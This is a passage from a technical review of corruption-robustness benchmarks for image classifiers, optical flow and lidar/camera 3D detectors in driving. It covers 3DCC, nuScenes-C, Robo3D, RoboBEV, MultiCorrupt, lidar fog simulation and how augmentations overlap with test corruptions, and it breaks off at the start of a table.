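The occlusion test used panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. Kar and colleagues compared two networks on Replica, measuring the IoU of selected objects as more of each object disappeared from view. The network trained on Omnidata was generally more robust than the one trained on Taskonomy.

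The effect of occlusion also depended on the type of object. The Omnidata network's score for a fridge hardly changed until half the fridge was hidden, while its score for a couch fell steadily. An average over all occluded objects would not show this difference. A similar test on streets could measure how much of a pedestrian a parked car can hide before a network misses the person, but it would need labelled 3D models of streets.

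#### ImageNet-3DCC

Kar and colleagues also made ImageNet-3DCC by applying corruptions from the new set to the ImageNet validation images. They scored models by mCE, the error relative to AlexNet, as in ImageNet-C. Models ranked similarly overall on the two benchmarks, with some exceptions. For example, ANT, a training method that uses noise, beat another method, AugMix, on ImageNet-C but only equalled it on ImageNet-3DCC.

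The overlap looks even larger in results from Yang and colleagues. The table gives the mCE of five classifiers before the researchers applied their method.

| Classifier | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 82.8 |
| VGG19 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 53.1 |

Across these and six more classifiers from the same comparison, the two scores correlate above 0.99 and rank the models in the same order. (Lower numbers on ImageNet-3DCC don't mean that it is easier, because AlexNet's errors also change.) Someone who only wants to rank ordinary classifiers learns little from the 3D version. It is more useful for its results on individual corruptions and for testing methods that may have become too specialised in 2D corruptions. Geometry should also make more difference on street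 scenes than on ImageNet's single-subject photographs.

### How strong is the evidence for realism?

Labelled photographs of real corruption are rare, so Kar and colleagues compared their images with output from Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program. They used each method to create 200 images with near or far focus, then measured the errors of a network that predicts surface normals. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.80. Errors under ordinary defocus blur and under shot noise, a control corruption, had clearly lower correlations with the After Effects errors.

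This is good evidence that the fast method can replace the slower one when simulating focus. It covers only depth of field, so it isn't evidence that the fog, motion blur or lighting is realistic. The comparison is also entirely synthetic, since the original images came from Hypersim, a computer-generated indoor dataset, and After Effects then added the blur. If both methods left out the same property of a real lens, their errors could still agree.

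In a second test, Kar and colleagues applied three corruptions to Replica scenes, once with true depth and once with depth estimated by MiDaS, for a total of 1,280 corrupted images. The correlation between the errors with true and estimated depth was 0.79. This supports using 3DCC on photographs without measured depth, at least indoors.

Streets extend much further than rooms, so errors in estimated depth could matter more in street scenes. Suppose a network places a car at 40 metres when it is 50 metres away. With $\beta = 0.02$, the program would calculate a transmission of 0.45 instead of 0.37, and the car would keep about a fifth more contrast than it should. The mistake could be much larger at the edge of an object, because a few pixels of a nearby pole might receive the fog meant for the building behind it.

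Kar and colleagues also measured how similar the corruptions are. For each pair, they correlated the changes that the two corruptions caused in a surface-normal network's predictions. A low correlation means that the two corruptions affect different images.

| Pairs of corruptions | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Both from ImageNet-C | 0.32 |
| Both from 3DCC | 0.28 |
| One from each | 0.30 |

These values show that the 3D set is diverse and doesn't simply repeat the 2D set, but not that it is realistic, since a collection of unrelated, absurd distortions would also have low correlations. The three values also differ little, so by this measure a 3D corruption resembles a 2D one about as much as two 2D corruptions resemble each other.

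### What happened when researchers took the idea outdoors?

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tested detectors on part of 3DCC using COCO, which contains many outdoor photographs. The near-total failures under the two motion blurs may have more than one cause. If the virtual camera moves mainly to one side of the original viewpoint, the smeared object is no longer centred in its box. Errors in estimated depth can also leave visible damage in the rendered views. The worst-case score includes these effects as well as the loss of detail that motion blur causes on a real camera.

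Corruptions that follow scene geometry have spread more slowly in driving segmentation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks on PASCAL VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K with 2D corruptions and left 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) for future work.

#### Rain and snow for moving cameras

Geometry matters especially for optical flow, which estimates how every visible point moves between two video frames, and for stereo vision, which finds matching points in two cameras. A snowflake has to move plausibly from one frame to the next and appear in the correct position in both cameras. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for these tasks that applies 20 corruptions to 2,000 frames from Spring, a computer-generated stereo video dataset. Its fog uses the same kind of distance-based model as above, and its raindrops and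 snowflakes follow paths through 3D space.

Because the true depth of the test frames is not public, Oei and colleagues calculated depth from estimated disparities. They used one strength for each corruption, set using SSIM. The main score compares a network's output on clean and corrupted frames. For optical flow, it is the average difference in pixels between the two motion estimates, so a lower score means the network is more stable. The table gives results for three networks.

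| Corruption | SSIM | SEA-RAFT | GMFlow | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.97 |
| Snow | 0.70 | 8.54 | 3.60 | 7.16 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 16.73 | 8.60 | 42.41 |

Rain was more than ten times as harmful as fog for all three networks, although both had the same SSIM. So adding geometry doesn't solve the problem of matching difficulty across corruptions.

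A network might seem unstable in rain just because it correctly reports the motion of the drops. To check this, Oei and colleagues recomputed the score without the pixels that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image. The score changed by at most 5%, so the errors had spread to the unaltered background. A network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect stability score, so the benchmark reports accuracy separately.

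Oei and colleagues also checked their results against real driving images. They compared the networks' errors on the noisiest 10% of frames from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, with their errors on the other frames. Networks that coped well with artificial noise generally coped well with real noise, except for FlowFormer. They conclude more broadly that their results carry over to the real world. However, the comparison covers only noise, which hardly depends on geometry, so it doesn't validate the rendered rain, snow and fog.

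*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) introduces two benchmarks that add controlled corruptions to driving videos from KITTI and first-person videos from the GoPro dataset. The scenes and camera movements are real, but the corruptions are artificial. Seven of them disrupt the consistency between frames. The paper tests 33 versions of 17 optical-flow methods.

#### Reconstructed and generated weather

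Several newer methods rebuild a scene in 3D and then add weather to it. *RainyGS* (2025) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft blobs of colour fitted to ordinary photographs. It simulates rain in the reconstructed scenes, including driving scenes from the Waymo dataset. *WeatherEdit* (2025) and *GSRAIN* (2026) also add weather to scenes represented this way. These reconstructions could eventually supply some of the scene geometry that street photographs lack.

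Generative models instead learn from images what bad weather looks like. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in driving scenes using a world model, a network trained to generate such scenes. It can create drops on the windscreen, moving wipers, splashes, reflections on wet roads and settled snow. The fog equation can't produce any of these, and simulation-based methods often did poorly on them in the comparison.

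With these methods, labels may no longer be correct, because a generative model may alter or remove a car, whereas the fog equation never moves one. In *RealWeather*'s tests, some competing methods preserved the scene better because they changed the weather less. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) used a text-guided image editor to create fog, night, rain and snow, and needed an extra filter to discard images with invented content. A benchmark would need a check at least as strict, because a detector would be penalized for missing any object that the editor had deleted.

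Researchers have validated some of this generated weather on real images, mostly by using it as training data. The study with the image editor tested detectors on real driving images from BDD100K and ACDC. Faster R-CNN benefited most from the generated images, and YOLO models benefited less. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) also trained a detector on artificial weather and tested it on ACDC. Its highest AP came from a version of the pipeline without a diffusion model, so more elaborate image generation didn't automatically produce better training data.

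If training on generated images improves a detector, that is only indirect evidence that the same images would make a good test, because even unrealistic rain may teach a detector to rely less on fine texture. A more relevant check for a benchmark is whether several detectors rank in the same order on generated rain as on real rain from similar streets.

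## How are lidar and multi-camera 3D detectors tested?

A 3D detector locates objects in the space around a vehicle, in metres, rather than in an image. For each car, pedestrian or cyclist, it predicts a class and a box with a position, size and heading. Some detectors use only cameras, and some use only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fusion detectors use both.

Image corruptions don't transfer directly to lidar because a lidar scan has no pixels. It is a point cloud, a list of points that each have three coordinates and an intensity (the strength of the returning light). JPEG compression and defocus blur have no obvious equivalent here, but a scan can go wrong in other ways:

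- Dust on the sensor can block a laser beam, which removes a whole row of points.
- A black car may reflect too little light to register.
- Fog droplets or another vehicle's lidar can produce false points where there is no object.

A fusion detector also has to match lidar points with the right part of the image, which requires the exact position and angle of each sensor and the exact time of each recording. If a jolt turns a camera by a degree or two, the camera and lidar may each still produce perfect data, but the lidar points will no longer line up with the image.

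The scoring differs from 2D detection too. KITTI, an early driving dataset with a lidar and front-view images, counts a car as found if the predicted and true boxes have a 3D IoU of at least 0.7. For a car 1.8 metres wide, an otherwise perfect box fails this test once it is about 32 centimetres too far to one side. The newer nuScenes dataset, which has six cameras and a 32-beam lidar covering all directions, instead checks the distance between the box centres on the ground. Its summary score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS), is

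$$NDS = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,mAP + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(1-\min(1,e_k)\right)\right]$$

where mAP is AP averaged over ten classes, and $e_1$ to $e_5$ are the average errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a car is parked). The evaluation measures these errors only on objects that the detector found, so a detector that misses most objects can still get a moderate NDS.

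### KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed 27 corruptions and applied them to the validation sets of three driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo. Recordings of real bad weather already existed, but they came from other cities, vehicles and sensors, so a low score on them could have causes other than the weather. Many of the corruptions in existing synthetic tests were unrealistic for driving.

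| Group | Lidar only | Cameras only | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | – | – | Snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight |
| Sensor | Lower density, cutout, crosstalk, lost field of view; Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise | Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise | – |
| Motion | Motion compensation | Motion blur | Moving object |
| Object | Local density loss, local cutout; local Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise | – | Shear, scale, rotation |
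| Alignment | – | – | Spatial and temporal misalignment |

Cutout removes clusters of points, as happens when a puddle returns no echo. Crosstalk imitates interference from another lidar by moving a small share of the points by several metres. The motion compensation corruption adds errors to the software step that corrects a scan for the car's own movement. Corruptions in the object group change only the data belonging to labelled objects. Temporal misalignment freezes one sensor's data while the other's keeps updating.

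Every corruption has five severity levels, which gives 135 conditions. KITTI-C leaves out three corruptions because KITTI labels objects only in front of the car and lacks the necessary timestamps and vehicle positions. *RoboFusion* (2024), a later paper on fusion detectors, notes that the training data stay clean.

The main score, $AP_{cor}$, averages AP over all corruptions and severity levels, so it is the 3D counterpart of mPC. The relative corruption error is the share of the clean score that a detector loses, which equals 1 − rPC.

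Each detector is tested only on the corruptions that affect its sensors. A lidar detector's average therefore covers different corruptions from a camera detector's, and Dong and colleagues warn against comparing the two averages directly.

#### Results for detectors from 2018 to 2022

Researchers still use these test sets. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C with the original metrics. Some papers use only part of the benchmark. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for example, uses only KITTI-C's rain, fog and strong sunlight conditions, so an average over its conditions is not a full $AP_{cor}$. The figures below come from the original 2023 tests of older detectors, so they don't show how well the best detectors perform in 2026.

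The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C for four of the ten detectors that Dong and colleagues tested there.

| Condition | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFormer (cameras) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59.3 | 41.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Gaussian noise, cameras | – | 15.0 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Lost field of view | 20.8 | – | 24.6 | 27.2 |
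| Motion compensation | 11.0 | – | 9.0 | 27.6 |
| Temporal misalignment | – | – | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Average of all tested | 49.8 | 22.8 | 58.7 | 61.0 |
| Share of clean score kept | 84% | 55% | 88% | 89% |

Dong and colleagues concluded that camera-only detectors are extremely vulnerable to corruption, that reliable detection requires lidar, and that fusion detectors are the most robust. Detectors that scored higher on clean data also generally did better under corruption.

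Whether fusion makes a detector more robust depends on the dataset. On clean KITTI data, the fusion detector Focals Conv has a slightly higher AP for cars than PV-RCNN, which uses only lidar (85.9 against 84.4). In KITTI-C's fog, Focals Conv drops to 44.6, while PV-RCNN still reaches 79.5. When Gaussian noise affects only the lidar, Focals Conv does better, with 82.1 against 65.1. Adding a camera therefore helped when its images stayed clean, but hurt when fog degraded both sensors. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both sensors at once, Focals Conv also fell below the lidar-only detectors.

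Weather also lowered accuracy far more on KITTI-C than on nuScenes-C. Snow reduced PV-RCNN's AP by 38% on KITTI-C, but it reduced CenterPoint's mAP by only 6% on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because the nuScenes training data already included rain and other bad weather. However, the two datasets also differ in their lidars, scoring rules and, for snow, simulation programs. The different snow programs can't fully explain the gap, because the gap is similar for rain, which was simulated with the same program on both datasets.

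#### Are motion errors really the greatest threat?

The largest losses on nuScenes-C came from motion compensation and lost field of view, and Dong and colleagues named motion-level corruptions as the most threatening group. The loss from motion compensation depends heavily on the severity settings. The benchmark's code adds random noise to the car's rotation matrix. Even at severity 1, noise of 0.02 can move a point 40 metres away by about 0.8 metres, and at severity 5 the shift is about 4 metres. The benchmark doesn't show whether real vehicles make errors this large, which would require measured positioning data.

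Lost field of view creates a problem with labels because objects outside the lidar's narrowed view still count. The corruption cuts that view from 360 degrees to between 210 and 90 degrees, or 42% of the full circle on average. CenterPoint kept 35% of its clean score, roughly what we would expect from a detector that receives no data from most of the scene. BEVFusion kept only 40%, which is more worrying because its six cameras still covered every direction.

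### Three other designs

An earlier benchmark, *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022), focused on lidar and argued that existing point cloud tests, with 7 and 15 corruptions, were too limited for safety-critical driving. Three later designs each test something that the set of 27 corruptions omits or covers less carefully.

| Benchmark | Sensors corrupted | Corruptions | Levels | Main additions |
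|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo3D | Lidar | 8 | 3 | Wet ground, missing beams, incomplete echoes, a change of lidar model |
| RoboBEV | Cameras | 8 | 3 | Failed cameras, lost frames |
| MultiCorrupt | Lidar and cameras | 10 | 3 | Fog and snow in physical units for both sensors |

Some of the resulting datasets share names. Robo3D also calls its test sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, and RoboBEV calls its own set nuScenes-C. A "nuScenes-C score" can therefore refer to a test with 27 corruptions across lidar and cameras, eight lidar corruptions, or eight camera corruptions.

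#### Robo3D

In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested 34 lidar detection and segmentation models on eight types of corruption. They used physical models to simulate fog, snow and wet ground, which reflects laser light away from the sensor. The other five corruptions use random changes. For example, they imitated missing beams by deleting the points from randomly chosen beams. The cross-sensor test removes beams and thins out the rest, as if the car had a cheaper lidar.

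The detectors were more robust than the segmentation models to motion blur and crosstalk, but less robust to fog, snow and wet ground. Kong and colleagues explain that small shifts of individual points affect a detector less than a segmentation model, because a detector only has to find whole objects while a segmentation model has to label every point. They also found that detectors trained on dense 64-beam scans were less robust to snow than those trained on the sparser nuScenes scans, which is another possible reason why snow did so much more harm on KITTI-C.

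Removing lidar points at random can misrepresent how a failure happens. Incomplete echoes occur mainly on dark vehicles, but the simulation deletes a percentage of points from vehicles and bicycles regardless of colour. This makes every vehicle a little sparser, whereas in a real scan one black car might vanish while the white car beside it looks normal.

#### RoboBEV

Many camera-based detectors combine the images from all sides of the car into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a map seen from above. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 30 camera-based models and three fusion models in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*. Six of their eight corruptions alter the images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur and fewer colours. The other two remove images. "Camera crash" switches off two, four or five of the six cameras, and "frame lost"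 drops individual images at random.

Detectors that scored higher on clean data did not always score higher on corrupted data. Sparse4D scored 54.4 NDS on clean data and DETR3D scored 42.2, but both averaged 29.9 under corruption. Detectors that estimate the distance of each pixel as a separate step were generally less robust to corruption, and snow and darkness disrupted those estimates most.

NDS understates the effect of camera failure. Under camera crash, one version of the detector BEVerse keeps 68% of its NDS, but its mAP falls from 35.1 to 11.6, about a third of the original, according to *RoboBEV* (2023), the first version of the study. The test leaves 39% of the cameras working on average, so the detector misses about as many objects as expected from the number of missing cameras. NDS falls less because it also measures how well the detector places the objects it still finds.

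Past frames can help if the detector uses enough of them. When frames were lost, SOLOFusion kept 56% of its NDS with a short history and 64% with short and long histories combined.

#### MultiCorrupt

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests five fusion detectors on nuScenes under ten corruptions. Three affect only the cameras, two affect only the lidar, and five affect both. The main score is a detector's nuScenes detection score (NDS) on corrupted data divided by its NDS on clean data.

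Two of their tests show that it matters which lidar points are lost. "Points reducing" deletes 70%, 80% or 90% of the points at random. "Beams reducing" leaves 16, 8 or 4 of the lidar's 32 beams. If every beam has the same number of points, this keeps more of them on average (about 29%, compared with 20%). Yet BEVFusion kept 87% of its NDS with random removal and only 68% with fewer beams, probably because random removal leaves a few points on most objects, whereas a distant pedestrian can fall entirely between the remaining beams.

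CMT was the most robust of the five detectors, keeping 86.5% of its NDS on average, and DeepInteraction was the least robust, at 79.5%. CMT keeps the data from the two sensors separate for longer, and its developers trained it with one sensor missing at random. DeepInteraction mixes the data early, so damage to one sensor's data can affect the other's. These differences plausibly explain the gap, but with only five detectors that differ in many ways, the comparison can't confirm it.

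### How fog passes through both sensors

Fog affects a camera and a lidar for the same physical reason, because droplets absorb and scatter light. But a laser pulse has to cross the fog twice, once on the way to the object and once on the way back. The share of its light that survives is therefore the square of the transmission $t$ in the camera fog model:

$$t_{lidar} = t^2 = e^{-2\alpha R}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the thickness of the fog (the earlier $\beta$) and $R$ the distance to the object. The table adds the lidar's values to the earlier camera example, with $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre:

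| Distance | Light from the object that reaches the camera | Laser light that survives the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 67% |
| 50 m | 37% | 14% |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% |

The fog simulation that Kong and colleagues use then handles each lidar point in three steps:

1. Reduce the point's intensity by the factor $e^{-2\alpha R}$.
2. Calculate the strongest echo that the fog itself would send back along the same beam.
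3. Compare the two. If the object's echo is stronger, keep the point in its place with the lower intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, replace the point with a false one in the fog.

In fog, a car 80 metres away may disappear from the lidar scan, and a cluster of false points may appear close to the sensor. These false points could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, and deleting random points from a scan would not reproduce them.

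The snow simulation works similarly, scattering snowflakes through the air and calculating which part of each laser beam they block or reflect. MultiCorrupt treats the flakes as opaque spheres and also models reflections from wet ground.

#### Do both sensors get the same fog?

Dong and colleagues add fog to camera images with a ready-made filter from an image library and a grey layer that grows stronger with severity. They add fog to lidar scans by setting a physical fog thickness, using the same five values as Foggy Cityscapes. At severity 3, the lidar scan corresponds to a visibility of 150 metres, but nothing ensures that the camera image does too.

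The weakness is clearest for snow. BEVFormer's score falls from 41.7 to 5.7 under an image filter with extra greying and darkening, while CenterPoint's falls from 59.3 to 55.9 under a physical simulation of laser beams. The difference may be due as much to the two ways of simulating snow as to the two sensors, so it is weak evidence that lidar copes better with snow.

Beemelmanns and colleagues come closest to a consistent test. They match the image fog to the lidar fog, so that both sensors get a visibility of about 300, 150 or 50 metres. They also use the same snowfall rates for both sensors: 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. In the fog tests, CMT kept 81% of its NDS and DeepInteraction kept 58%.

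Xie and colleagues leave fog and snow out of their fusion tests because corrupting the images while the lidar stayed clean would be unrealistic. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies fog, snow and motion blur to both sensors, matching the corruptions by severity level. This is simpler than matching visibility, but the same severity level may not represent the same weather for both sensors.

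### What happens when sensors disagree or fail

#### Misalignment

Tests of spatial misalignment give conflicting results. On KITTI-C, misaligning the lidar and camera lowered EPNet's AP from 82.7 to 35.1 and Focals Conv's from 85.9 to 43.0. On nuScenes-C, the same settings had almost no effect, with BEVFusion's NDS falling from 71.40 to 71.35. Yet in MultiCorrupt, which also uses nuScenes, misalignment left BEVFusion with only 70.5% of its NDS.

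The KITTI-C detectors attach image features directly to individual lidar points, which may make them more sensitive to misalignment than the nuScenes detectors. This can't explain the difference between the two nuScenes tests, but TransFusion's results in MultiCorrupt may help explain it. TransFusion kept 98.5% of its NDS when camera images were missing but only 68.5% when the sensors were misaligned. A detector that hardly needs the images should not lose so much just because they no longer match the points. MultiCorrupt may be rotating the points themselves, which would also move them away from the labelled boxes. A rotation of 3 degrees, the strongest setting, shifts a car 40 metres away by 2.1 metres. Alternatively, misleading images may do more harm than missing ones.

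#### Does fusion still help when one sensor fails?

Xie and colleagues compared BEVFusion with versions of the same detector trained on only one sensor. To simulate camera failure, they blacked out all six camera images. A complete lidar failure reduced every fusion detector's score to zero, so they instead kept only the lidar points in a 90-degree sector in front of the car.

| Trained on | Working sensors in the test | mAP | NDS |
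|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Lidar | 64.7 | 69.3 |
| Cameras | Cameras | 35.6 | 41.2 |
| Both | Both | 68.5 | 71.4 |
| Both | Lidar only | 62.5 | 68.0 |
| Both | Cameras and a quarter of the lidar's view | 7.9 | 33.4 |

With both sensors working, the fusion detector scores 3.8 points of mAP higher than the lidar-only version. When the camera images are black, it scores 2.2 points lower than the lidar-only version, because it has learned to rely on useful images.

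Losing most of the lidar is far more serious. Although all six cameras still work, the fusion detector's mAP is less than a quarter of the camera-only version's. NDS again understates the failure, since 29 of the remaining 33 points come from the error terms for the few objects the detector still finds. If the fault were detected, switching to a separate camera-only detector would work much better.

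Partial camera damage was less harmful. BEVFusion stayed ahead of the lidar-only version with blurred, overexposed or colour-reduced images, and even when some cameras had failed. The exception was darkness, which lowered the NDS to 67.9, about the same as with completely black images.

### Which corruptions are new?

Most of the camera corruptions come from ImageNet-C or resemble its types. Noise, motion blur, brightness, fog and snow are reused with new settings. RoboBEV's fog has the same kind of thickness setting as ImageNet-C's flat overlay, with the same value of 3 at its strongest level, so it also ignores distance. This flaw matters more for a detector that has to estimate how far away a car is.

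A middle group of corruptions adapts image corruptions to lidar. Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, for example, are applied to point coordinates instead of pixel values. Versions of these three noises account for nine of the 27 corruptions in the set by Dong and colleagues, or a third, whereas noise makes up a fifth of ImageNet-C. Lidar "motion blur" also belongs in this group. Robo3D simulates it by adding random jitter to the points, although a real jolt would tend to move neighbouring points together.

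The corruptions specific to these sensors are crosstalk, missing beams, incomplete echoes, wet ground, motion compensation errors, failed cameras and misalignment. Physically simulated lidar fog and snow are also new, although they share their names with ImageNet-C corruptions, because they create false points at specific distances. These types exposed weaknesses that a copy of ImageNet-C would have missed. On nuScenes-C, Gaussian noise in the images lowered BEVFusion's mAP by 4 points, while a delay between its sensors lowered it by 19.

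The benchmarks' severity levels are less well founded, except those for fog and snow. The benchmarks would need fault records from vehicles to show which levels of crosstalk, lost beams or alignment errors occur on the road, and how often. Some teams already use such corruptions to prepare detectors for damage. For example, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds six types of simulated corruption to its training data, all at severity 4 of 5.

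## Can training raise the score without raising general robustness?

The rules of ImageNet-C and its detection version are meant to keep the test corruptions out of training, but banning them by name isn't enough. Researchers often train on altered copies of the training images (data augmentation), and an alteration with a different name can produce almost the same picture as a test corruption. The network then scores better on that corruption without necessarily handling any other kind of damage better.

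Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They trained classifiers with several kinds of augmentation, but not motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes, such as shifting the image, helped a lot, but colour changes didn't help. Their training method sometimes overlays several altered copies of an image, and when the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks like a blurred photograph.

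### How similar is an augmentation to a corruption?

To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues used a classifier trained without any of the augmentations under study. They fed it each image before and after a transform $t$, which could be an augmentation or a corruption, and compared the features in its last hidden layer. The average change describes the transform:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

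Here $\hat{f}(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, and the average is taken over 100 images. Two transforms count as similar if they change the features in similar ways, even if their code has nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many different transforms, so the researchers also had to decide which of them should count. They trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until impulse noise had almost disappeared from the mixture. A network evidently needs only a few similar examples, so the measure uses the closest one:

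$$d = \min_{a \in A}\left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\rVert$$

$A$ is a sample of 100,000 transforms from the scheme, and $\bar{f}_c$ is the average feature change that the corruption causes. Mintun and colleagues call $d$ the minimal sample distance.

They combined nine basic image changes in every possible way, which gave 512 augmentation schemes, and trained a classifier with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, schemes closer to the corruption generally produced lower errors on it (a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 means identical order). Closeness failed to predict error for some corruptions, including brightness.

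Some of the similarities are hard to guess from the names. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, turned out to be similar to frosted-glass blur as well as to the noise corruptions. Frosted-glass blur shuffles pixels at random, which affects the network much as noise does.

The same problem affects the four corruptions that ImageNet-C and the detection benchmarks reserve for validation. They include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues therefore consider them unsuitable for checking whether robustness extends to new kinds of damage.

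### What happened on dissimilar corruptions?

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar, a second test made of corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that cover part of the image, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space. They set the five severity levels so that a classifier with ordinary training had about the same average error on both tests. They settled on the selection method before looking at any results for the augmentation methods.

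The table gives average error rates in percent for ResNet-50 classifiers. The last two columns show the improvement over ordinary training, calculated by subtraction.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
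| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method still beat ordinary training on the new test, but all of them lost some of their advantage, and some lost much more than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new test AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. Patch Gaussian also fell behind AutoAugment, which it had beaten by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C, so the ImageNet-C ranking of these methods did not hold for the new corruptions.

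To check whether the new test was harder for robust models in general, Mintun and colleagues ran it on five classifiers whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as architecture or more training data. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent increase. This supports the explanation that the augmentation methods had partly fitted the older corruptions.

The averages also depend on individual corruption types. Without the noise pattern and the checkerboard, two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary training (57.4%). The noise pattern is conceptually close to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues suspect their distance measure was inaccurate for it. Part of the remaining gain may therefore come from another overlap.

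ImageNet-C-bar is a demanding test because it was designed with corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C. Gains on ImageNet-C would probably carry over better to a new corruption picked at random, since it would likely be closer to the original fifteen. The new corruptions, such as checkerboards and sparkles, are also no more natural than the originals. The result limits what a good ImageNet-C score can prove, but it doesn't predict how a model will perform on a road.

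These experiments covered only classifiers. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-C-bar only for classification and tested detectors on COCO-C. The same approach would suit detection, although any corruption that warps the image would require moving the bounding boxes to match.

### Stylized training for detectors

In their 2019 detection study, Michaelis and colleagues followed the rule against training on test corruptions. To improve robustness, they used a style-transfer network to repaint each training image with the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The shapes and positions of objects stay recognisable, so the original boxes still apply. The idea, taken from earlier work on classifiers, is that a network that can't rely on texture will learn to rely on shape.

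They trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the repainted images alone, and on both together.

| Test set | Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | Original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| PASCAL | Stylized | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| PASCAL | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | Original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
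| Cityscapes | Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | Stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Cityscapes | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on stylized images alone gave the highest rPC on all three datasets, but never the highest mPC. On COCO, a developer who chose by rPC would pick the worst of the three detectors on both clean and corrupted images. Training on both stylized and original images gave the highest mPC on all three datasets. Clean performance fell only slightly on PASCAL and Cityscapes, and by 1.7 points on COCO.

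Michaelis and colleagues also tried stylized images at an earlier stage, when the backbone learns to classify ImageNet photographs. This helped less. On COCO, the best version raised mPC from 15.5 to 16.2, compared with a rise from 18.2 to 20.4 when the detector itself trained on both kinds of image. (The starting scores differ because the pretraining test used an older version of Faster R-CNN.)

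The improvement appeared fairly consistently across the corruption types, so it is unlikely to be a narrow fit to one of them. But it may not fully carry over to other corruptions. In the classifier tests above, the gain from Stylized-ImageNet was only a third as large on the dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that changing textures helps mostly with fine, high-frequency damage, which is more common in ImageNet-C than in the dissimilar set. If the same is true of detectors, part of the 5-point gain on Cityscapes would disappear on a different set of corruptions. The gains were much smaller on real images of rain, snow and darkness.

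### Training with 3D corruptions

Kar and colleagues proposed 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) for training as well as testing. They added three 3D corruptions to the training images: focus blur, camera motion and changed lighting. The table shows the effect on a transformer that predicts surface normals. The first three rows are average errors multiplied by 100, and the last row is an angular error on a different scale. Lower is better in all rows.

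| Test images | No corruptions in training | With 2D corruptions | With 2D and 3D corruptions |
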